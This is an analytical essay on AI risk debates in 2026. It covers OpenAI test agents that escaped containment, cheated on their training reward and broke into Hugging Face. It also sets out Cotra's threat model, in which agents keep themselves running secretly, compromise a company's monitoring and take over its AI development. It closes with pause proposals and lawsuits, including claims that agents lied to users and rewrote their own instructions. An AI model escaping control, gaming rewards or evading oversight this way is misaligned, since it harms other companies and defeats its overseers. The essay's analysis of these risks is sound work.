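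Cotra goes much further. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, this incident feels to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep themselves running secretly inside an AI company. She thinks they could then plausibly compromise the company's monitoring and bring newer models under their influence, until they controlled its AI development. The evidence for the first part of the incident is good, since the investigators had the agents' messages. But no one has a way to measure how close an incident is to a takeover, and the later steps are a forecast.

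Near-term researchers more often blame the company. Boyan Milanov, a senior research scientist at AI Now, told *The New York Times* in October that AI companies are responsible for failing to implement standard cybersecurity protocols. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Khlaaf accuses OpenAI of "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident. She also objects to the word "rogue" because, she says, the agents had a faulty reward and were working on a task OpenAI had given them. Like Talia Ringer, she thinks talk of autonomy excuses the company. Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* likewise calls the incident a chain of poor human decisions.

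OpenAI's own account supports much of this criticism. In late May, staff noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI ran these tests without the protections it uses in its commercial products and without the software that monitors models' written reasoning. The company calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls made the model over 100 times less likely to compromise other systems.

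The claim that basic precautions would have been enough is less convincing. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, and the agents escaped partly through previously unknown flaws. Disconnecting the machines completely would presumably have worked, as a reader of Cotra's essay suggested, but a company that sells agents to do people's work online cannot keep them all disconnected.

Both readings are mostly true. Weak security let the agents get out, but an ordinary program in the same environment would have stayed put. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common and more elaborate during training, and that training had rewarded it. It had also set the agents tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. Several outside experts blame both the models and the people running them. In Poltorak's *Understanding What Causes Autonomous AI Systems to Misbehave*,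 Lili Su of Northeastern University attributes such incidents to gaps in training and human configuration errors. Gary Marcus said in PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* that people should worry both about the agents and about whether the companies know what they are doing.

Negligence is also a worrying explanation. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, says that competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own. If he is right, a developer could neglect the same precautions with a much more capable model. Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate* reports that Dario Amodei said smaller incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This is consistent with either negligence or dangerous model behaviour, because companies under the same pressure could all have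 both poor security and badly behaved models.

A third interpretation is that good management could not have ruled the incident out. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems, however well people run them. He thought society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies. The foundation instead favours learning from the accidents. It cites the Morris worm, a student's program that disabled about a tenth of the machines on the internet in 1988 and led to the first organised team to respond to computer emergencies.

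The Breakthrough Journal also argues for calm. It says that every prominent incident has involved models under test, often with their safeguards switched off, and compares these tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits. The comparison works for what developers learn from a test, but a good test flight does not damage another company's property. Cotra worries that the next accident may be less instructive, because these agents put little effort into hiding from people and she is not sure that later ones will leave such a clear record.

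### What a 10% chance means

Evan Hubinger estimates that future AI systems have a more than 10% chance of causing extinction within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Manx Radio quotes him as saying that the risk from present models is low and that he fears a superintelligence produced by AI systems building smarter versions of themselves.

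Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain by seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of the days with that forecast, but nobody can check an extinction estimate this way. Hubinger's number is a degree of belief, which means roughly that he thinks extinction is more likely than drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI company such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside hear a level of danger they would never accept from a plane or a drug.

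The estimate depends heavily on the probability assigned to each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years, a 40% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that everybody dies if they do. Multiplying these gives 10%. Someone else who chooses 20%, 10% and 10% gets 0.2%, which is fifty times lower. No experiment can yet show who is right about the last step.

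Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, calls estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI "prophecies". In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), he says they all depend on untestable assumptions about the events that would lead to extinction.

In 2025 Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND tried to examine those events directly by asking whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that nobody could rule out extinction, but that anyone attempting it would have to overcome significant constraints. The newspaper takes the study as grounds for dismissing the fear. The Breakthrough Journal finds it less reassuring. It says RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war only because there are too few usable warheads, and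 that such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people or even billions. It also says RAND found extinction through changes to the climate plausible. The journal concludes that extinction is the wrong standard for judging whether AI is safe. That seems right for most purposes, since no sensible government would tolerate a billion deaths just because some people would survive.

Many other AI researchers share Hubinger's fear. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major conferences, most of them academics with no ties to companies. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This outcome is broader than Hubinger's because it includes cases where people survive. The survey is good evidence that people outside the companies share the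 fear, but not that the number is accurate, because the researchers, like Hubinger, had no past cases to learn from.

It is also unclear whose expertise should count. Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on British television, and Prospect complains that the interviewer could only express astonishment. The magazine also quotes Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the paper that led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Bender objects to how the news presents people in the industry as the experts. An engineer may know better than anyone how a model learns, but whether the model could start a war or an epidemic also depends on armies, laboratories and hospitals.

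Hubinger's figure is also hard to dismiss altogether, because anyone who says that society can safely ignore extinction is assuming that its probability is very low, and nobody can measure that either. The exact figure matters less than people on either side sometimes imply. On long-term researchers' reasoning, most of the precautions they want would still be worthwhile if the estimate fell from 10% to 1%, but very few would be if it fell to one in a billion. Hubinger's figure can show how worried he is, but a regulator could not use it as a measured failure rate.

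### Capable but unreliable

Some of the scepticism about extinction rested on the claim that AI is weak. In November 2025, for example, El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* challenged each link in the chain from self-improving AI to superintelligence to human extinction. The mathematical results of 2026, including a model's solution to the invariant subspace problem, have refuted the idea that these systems are weak at reasoning and only rearrange what people already know. They do not settle the other objections.

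Recent evidence still supports the claim that AI is unreliable. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had already got wrong. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the test is weaker evidence about tasks that involve only text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure how well a model can do at its best, not how badly it can do.

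The two findings are compatible because failed attempts do less harm in mathematics than in most fields. The OpenAI model that solved or made progress on 372 problems had attempted about 4,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. Succeeding on fewer than one problem in ten was still impressive, because mathematicians can check a proof and ignore the failed attempts. A system that decides benefits claims needs a much higher success rate, because each time it fails, someone does not get paid.

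Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent has a 97% chance of getting each step right and cannot correct its mistakes, it will complete 20 steps without an error about 54% of the time and 100 steps about 5% of the time. Real agents do better than this because they check their work, but the calculation shows why a high score on single questions is weak evidence that an agent can work unsupervised for a week.

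Unreliability could make a takeover harder, since a plan to seize power would presumably have many steps. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got in each other's way, and some refused to take part. But attackers do not need to be reliable if there are enough of them, because defenders have to stop every one. If 700 agents each had an independent 1% chance of finding a way into a system, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%.

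Faults make a capable AI system more dangerous, so critics who now argue that AI is too faulty to be dangerous have it backwards. A system that ignores its limits is only a nuisance while it is weak, and a strong system may be very useful if it always respects them. The agents in July were strong enough to break into another company but too unreliable to stay within their assigned task. Near-term researchers have long warned about unreliable systems in hospitals and welfare offices, and that warning becomes more serious as systems grow more capable, because people will trust them with more.

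### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

The argument so far has assumed what Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls a decisive risk, in which people lose control at a clear moment. Her 2025 article *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* also describes an accumulative risk, in which a society weakens until it collapses after a shock it could once have withstood. Her scenario combines manipulation, insecure systems, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and violations of rights.

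Each of these harms already exists in a milder form, and they could reinforce each other until they cause a catastrophe, even without superintelligence. Suppose that fake recordings become so common that voters stop believing real ones. Employers automate many jobs, and governments increase their surveillance of people who protest, who then trust official statements even less. Meanwhile, hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on the same few AI models. Then a cyberattack shuts down the electricity supply in several countries. Governments tell people where to find water and ask them to stay calm, but few believe them, and the emergency services rely on the systems that have failed. Shortages lead to fighting, and neighbouring states blame each other for the attack.

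If Kasirzadeh is right, the evidence that near-term researchers collect is also evidence about existential risk. A study of lost trust or of hospitals' dependence on one supplier would measure part of the danger directly, whereas nobody can directly measure the danger from a machine that does not exist yet. Waiting for a single dramatic warning, such as the Hugging Face incident, would also be a mistake, because a gradual decline might never produce one.

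One objection is that societies recover. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and the world wars destroyed cities and governments, but neither ended civilisation. To count as existential, the damage would have to be permanent, so Kasirzadeh has to explain why people could not rebuild this time. One plausible explanation, though hard to demonstrate, is that global dependence on the same technology might leave no unaffected region to help.

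The accumulative account has some of the weaknesses that critics find in the decisive one. Nobody knows how much lost trust or unemployment would make a society collapse, or whether the harms would multiply or just add up. People also respond to harm by passing laws and changing their habits, so a trend that looks dangerous in one decade may reverse in the next. Vermeer's complaint about untestable assumptions also applies, although researchers can at least measure the early stages.

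Some near-term researchers may not want to rely on the argument that present harms could contribute to civilisational collapse. A woman who loses her benefits because of a faulty algorithm has suffered an injustice whether or not it brings collapse closer. If harms received attention only as steps towards extinction, those affecting small or powerless groups would be the easiest to neglect, because they would probably contribute least to a general collapse.

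The two kinds of risk also overlap. Cotra's takeover would begin with a small hidden foothold and grow as the company handed over more of its work. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) thinks extinction could come quickly, through a rogue AI, or slowly, through "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose their influence. The slower route resembles Kasirzadeh's, but the contributor still wants an international ban on more powerful AI. Such a ban would do little about the surveillance, manipulation and shared dependence that existing systems make possible.

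## Demands to slow or stop development

Calls to slow AI down ask for quite different things, though news coverage tends to describe them all as calls for a pause. Critics of the frontier companies make four separate demands:

- **A temporary pause** would stop developers from training stronger models for a set time, so that safety work could catch up.
- **A conditional prohibition** would forbid one kind of AI until its developers met certain conditions, however long that took.
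- **The ability to slow down later** would mean creating ways to verify and enforce a slowdown without starting one yet.
- **Limits on where and how companies build AI** would restrict such things as data centres and training data, and might slow development as a side effect.

Someone can support one of these demands and oppose the others. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the employees who signed a July 2026 statement on slowing down, said "they don't want a pause", according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

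Most of the argument about pace has concerned four texts. The Future of Life Institute organised two of them, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) and the *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025). The third is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter signed by employees of AI companies, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The fourth is Dario Amodei's later September essay, which reuses the letter's title.

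| Text | What it asks for | Who would have to act | Main grounds | Who backed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training anything stronger than GPT-4 | All AI developers, or governments if developers refuse | A race to build systems that nobody can reliably control | 27,565 people by May 2023, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk |
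| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and public support | Nobody named | Lost jobs, freedom and control, and possible extinction | More than 71,000 people, including Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | An international effort to create tools for slowing down | The US government | AI may soon automate AI research, and competition keeps anyone from slowing alone | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies |
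| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Slower improvement in what models can do | Companies first, then governments | AI systems already help to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis |

### The pause letter and the reply to it

The 2023 letter came out two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. During the six-month pause it called for, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, have outsiders audit them, and ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard for a criminal conviction. That was a lot to ask in that time, since researchers could not explain how their models worked. The letter also did not specify what should happen if the protocols weren't ready. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little.

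The letter also lacked a clear threshold. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. A developer could measure power by the computing used in training, by test scores or by how the model performed in use, and the last two are known only after training. The threshold would have constrained OpenAI much more than its competitors, which could have spent the six months catching up. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and none of the leading developers announced a pause.

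In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute admitted that somebody had maliciously added false names to the list of signatures before the institute was ready to publish, and that some real signatories disagreed with parts of the letter.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper at the centre of Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google, is the first work listed in the letter's footnotes, where it is cited as evidence of "profound risks to society and humanity". Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected in a reply that DAIR (2023) published three days after the letter appeared.

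They accepted some of the recommendations, including systems that mark synthetic media and record where it came from, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. They also agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions of this kind. But they did not want to leave these decisions to academics enjoying an "AI summer" either, because those academics largely depended on Silicon Valley for money.

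They rejected the letter's account of the danger, arguing that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" inflate what the software can do, lead people to trust it uncritically, and make it seem responsible for what its builders have done. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms, and said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They listed three: the exploitation of workers and massive theft of data, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and damages the supply of information, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also objected to a footnote that gave eugenics as an example of a technology with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused, as if its harms had only been potential.

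They wanted regulation to enforce transparency. It would ensure that people could always tell when they were looking at synthetic media, and require companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs. Companies would also have to make their tools safe and be accountable for what those tools produced. The people AI affects most would have a say. The reply mentions immigrants who face "digital border walls", women forced to wear specific clothing, workers traumatised by filtering models' outputs, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills.

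The claim that the letter addressed none of the present harms is a little unfair. The letter's signatories worried about propaganda and lost jobs, and they asked for auditing, new regulators and liability for harm. But they did not mention data workers or artists, and their main demand, a pause, would have done little to help either group.

Gebru and her co-authors reject the idea that the AI race is "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run", though they never argue that a slower pace would be bad. After a six-month pause, a company could still use the same data, pay its workers the same wages and build the same product.

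### Prohibiting superintelligence

The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so. It has no deadline and makes no comparison with an existing model, so it avoids two of the letter's difficulties. Its organisers still want AI tools that solve specific problems in areas such as health, energy and education.

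The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They include five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders, a retired head of the American armed forces and Prince Harry. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, also signed.

The institute published a poll of Americans at the same time. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64% thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who liked the present lack of regulation, so his 95% could include people who were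 unsure, or who wanted rules but did not object to the race. The 64%, still a clear majority, is the better measure of support for the statement.

Tegmark also said that experts wanted to "ban" superintelligence, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) used the same word. Russell, who signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Both descriptions are reasonable. The requirement resembles the rule that a medicine must pass trials before it is sold, which is not usually called a ban. But no one yet knows how to show that a superintelligence would be safe, so for now the requirement would work as a ban.

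The scope of the prohibition is less clear. The statement's introduction describes systems that significantly outperform all people on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release says "most". AI's abilities are so uneven that a system could meet the looser definition years before the stricter one. Developers also discover much of what a model can do only after training it. A prohibition that took effect when a model proved superintelligent would come too late, so regulators would have to stop development at some earlier point, which the statement does not specify.

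Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a stricter version. The day after Jacob Coxon resigned, Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. The bill he and Casar now promote would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar described the target as "AI too powerful for humans to control". On that description, their aim is close to Russell's, but the 2025 statement would let development resume if scientists solved the problem of control and the public agreed, while a permanent ban would stay until Congress repealed it. Bengio has a reason to prefer the conditional version because he is trying to design safe AI.

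### Preparing to slow down

"Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Its signatories say that society may need the option to "buy time", but that nobody has the technical or political means to slow all the leading developers together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to create those means, but do not ask anyone to slow down now.

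They don't specify the tools, but these would have to include a way to verify compliance. If American and Chinese companies agreed to limit training, each side would want to know that the other wasn't hiding a training run. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity, but it is more difficult to tell from outside whether their chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

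Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures by early August. Mowshowitz reproduces an earlier tally, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. The signatories are a small minority of staff overall, but they include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. The statement is therefore better evidence of senior people's views than of most employees' views.

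The signatories want the same tools for very different purposes. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping and promised to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever". Their colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

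Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had signed the 2023 letter, criticised the new statement for "softpedaling". The statement opens with the hope that AI could create a better future, and Soares objected that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse would not begin by praising the commute. He also thought "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security failures to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less important signatories.

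That is a fair defence of a first step. The statement's larger weakness is that it gives no criteria for using the tools. A company can therefore endorse the option to slow down and still reject every proposal to use it as premature. OpenAI's endorsement said only that the world might need to slow development "at some point in the future". Such an open date is hard to reconcile with Pachocki's warning on 7 September that the world was unprepared.

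State legislators had already asked for more. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted on 4 September, the lawmakers who led the passage of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate the pace of development. They thought coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's speed limit

Eight days after the legislators' letter, Amodei called for a slowdown to begin. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the entire internet. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Developers would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they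 had.

The first of his plan's three steps is for each company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. According to Infobae, evaluators at Anthropic would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing. This access would make a slowdown easier to verify but would not itself slow development.

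Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need the government's help because competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Finally, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian states. Amodei suggested an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he thought was just about possible, and compared it to the SALT treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. That may make a treaty harder to negotiate.

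Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Singh's *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026). Governments were much less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to shut China out of AI governance. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and a company in the lead has the least to lose if everyone slows equally.

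In November Amodei specified the speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait and that developers could use the model for safety work in the meantime.

A simple calculation shows why a fixed wait might matter. Suppose that a new model takes 12 months to build, and that each model halves the time needed for the next one. The second takes 6 months, the third 3 months, and so on. The total for n models is

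24 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) months

so ten models take just under 24 months, and most of them arrive in the last few weeks. Now add a wait of 90 days between one model and the next. Ten models include nine waits, or about 27 months, and the total rises to roughly 51 months. People would have at least 90 days to study each model, however fast the development had become. With the 14 days that Anthropic is trying out, the total would be only about 28 months.

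These numbers are invented, and the real effect would probably be smaller. During the wait, a company could keep developing the next model with the help of an older one. The wait would also not limit the size of each step, so a single generation could still be much more dangerous than the last. Amodei's other proposal is meant to address this by letting regulators block the training or use of a model that passed a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power but has not proposed specific levels.

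### Opposing data centres

Near-term researchers have seldom campaigned for a pause on training. They and their allies have had more effect on pace by opposing data centres, where the grievances are local and a town council can reject a project. In Memphis, residents of largely Black neighbourhoods have fought xAI over pollution from its data centre's gas turbines, which the company began running without air permits. In December 2025, more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres, and Sanders called for one the same month.

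At the People's AI Assembly in October 2026, New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, argued that the spread of AI is not inevitable, as Gebru and her co-authors had argued in 2023. On this view, residents who refuse a data centre are also making a decision about AI that companies would otherwise make for them.

On 3 November, voters in 10 states faced 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Capital B, a news organisation that covers Black communities, reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents mostly complained of electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These are good reasons to oppose a data centre, but they are not objections to powerful AI. Many of the same voters might accept a data centre that paid for its own electricity and used little water.

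A limit on construction is also a fairly loose limit on what models can do. A model's strength depends roughly on the amount of computing used to train it, multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses that computing. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued through a two-year freeze on construction, a company could by the end get as much from its existing machines as it would have got from eight times as many at the start.

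If the company would otherwise have quadrupled its machines in those two years, the freeze would leave it with an eightfold gain instead of a 32-fold one. The slowdown might be larger than this calculation suggests, because researchers need computing to discover more efficient methods. It might be smaller if the company moves chips from serving customers to training, or builds in another country.

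A limit on capability would protect a town just as poorly. If a law froze models at their present strength, companies would still want more data centres to run them for more customers, and people in Memphis would still breathe the fumes from the data centres there.

### Two cases

Suppose a company wants to train a stronger model in data centres it already owns. Under the 2023 letter, it would have to wait at least six months, since any new frontier model would be far stronger than GPT-4. The superintelligence statement would stop it only if the new model counted as superintelligent, which the company would presumably deny. "Pacing the Frontier" would let the company go ahead while governments worked on the tools for stopping such training. Amodei's proposed law might block the training run, depending on levels that nobody has set. A ban on new data centres would not affect the run.

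Suppose a welfare office uses one of today's models to decide who receives benefits, and the model wrongly rejects disabled applicants. A pause on training stronger models would leave this one in use. It is not superintelligent and isn't building its own successor, so restrictions on either wouldn't apply to it. It might well pass the tests in Amodei's plan, which Diario TI lists as biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Limits on construction might make computing more expensive, but hardly enough to make the office return to human caseworkers.

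The rules that Gebru and her co-authors wanted in 2023 would help the applicants more. Applicants would know more about the data behind the model, and its makers would be accountable for its mistakes. But an office could disclose everything and still reject people. Preventing that would require a law governing how the office uses the model and giving applicants a way to appeal.

A critic who worries about both cases therefore needs at least two policies, because the pause that looks most drastic in the first case is useless in the second, and a rule about welfare decisions would not delay the stronger model at all.

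### What has slowed so far

The clearest delays have affected particular models. Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause model training, Axios reported in July. OpenAI also deactivated the research prototype involved and restricted access to it. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra two months later.

Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January and may delay it further. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company has moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. Amodei describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

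The US government has also delayed models, despite Trump's hostility to a slowdown. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. These orders show that a government can hold back a product at short notice, but they applied to models the companies had already trained and did not stop anyone from developing new ones.

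There is little sign that AI as a whole is advancing more slowly. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress at the company stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at that speed would produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. Only pretraining has stopped, and other work on Anthropic's models continues.

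Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition to data centers, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Some of those projects have probably gone ahead since or moved elsewhere, and the companies continue to sign contracts for computing on a far larger scale.

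## Laws each group wants for AI companies

Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT coached people, some of them teenagers, to kill themselves or hurt others (Levy, 2026, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*). They also accuse OpenAI of creating agents that hacked into other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. OpenAI answered that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and has found no other incident comparable to the July attack on Hugging Face. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

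The two complaints help compare the laws each group wants. In one, a chatbot encourages a suicidal sixteen-year-old and discourages him from telling his parents, which Arizona says ChatGPT has sometimes done. In the other, a model escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company's computers. Near-term researchers mostly want laws that would help people like the teenager, while long-term researchers want laws that would prevent a much worse escape.

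### Suing under existing law

Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks AI companies talk as if no law applied to them. In *Slippery slop*, she lists laws that do apply, including product liability, negligence and consumer protection, and says judges have already let several such cases against AI companies proceed.

The teenager's family could argue that the chatbot was a defective product because the company could have designed it more safely. They could also claim negligence, which would require showing that the company owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused the harm. Causation is often the hardest part to prove, since the company can point to other problems in his life. A state suing under consumer protection law can usually avoid having to prove it by showing that the company misled the public about safety, whether or not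 this led to a particular death.

The eight states want penalties, damages, the profits OpenAI made from young users it harmed, and changes to how ChatGPT treats teenagers. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also want to stop OpenAI developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. A consumer protection suit could therefore give long-term researchers a restriction they have failed to get from Congress.

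The escaped model is harder to fit into existing law. Hugging Face could claim negligence, but American courts often refuse damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss. Hacking laws mostly punish people who break in on purpose, and OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack anyone. The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), complains that many people treat OpenAI's lack of intent as decisive for both the break-ins and the suicides. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would make it easier to sue by making developers and operators liable when their agents hack into other systems.

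Campaigners against catastrophic risk have also gone to court. On 12 November the Alliance for Secure AI and three other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them developing more advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* explains that they rely on California's law against unfair business practices and claim that the companies have created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or enjoyment. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the plaintiffs use the executives' own warnings as evidence, including Amodei's suggestion in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of a disastrous outcome. A judge may still be reluctant to halt an industry over a harm that has not happened.

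Lawsuits can change how companies behave, but slowly. In August 2026 Meta settled with nearly every state, agreeing to pay $18 billion and make Facebook and Instagram safer for children. Khan dates Meta's attempts to regulate itself to around 2018, so a child who was ten then was an adult by the settlement. Courts can also order a company to stop. According to the Los Angeles Times, a court effectively ended hydraulic gold mining in California in 1884, after the miners had already devastated the Sacramento Valley.

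Liability also deters companies too little when a disaster could cause more damage than they can pay for. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage to others is $5 billion, but the company can lose only the $50 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $500 million. The Common Dreams essay *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* applies the same reasoning to extinction and calls for licensing in addition to liability and financial backing.

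### Rules that apply before the harm

Licensing shifts the burden of proof from the victim, who has to show in court that a product was dangerous, to the company, which has to show a licensing authority that its product is safe. Yoshua Bengio wants this for frontier AI, and leading near-term researchers have asked for something close to it. After the US Senate held nine closed-door forums on AI that ended in a list of proposals, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute issued a statement that called the forums a "stalling tactic" and demanded rules that make companies show their products are safe before releasing them.

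The two versions of the licence differ in what a company would have to prove, and when. Bengio wants approval before training as well as before release, because a dangerous model could escape while its developer is still testing it. A licence designed to protect the teenager would require long trial conversations with simulated users in distress, which a developer can run only on a model it has already trained. One authority could carry out both kinds of check, but legislators would have to write both into the law.

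Independent audits are less demanding, since an auditor checks a company but may not have the power to stop it. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have made the largest developers hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day. But the auditors would have checked companies' plans for catastrophic risks, so a company could have passed even if its chatbot was dangerous for teenagers.

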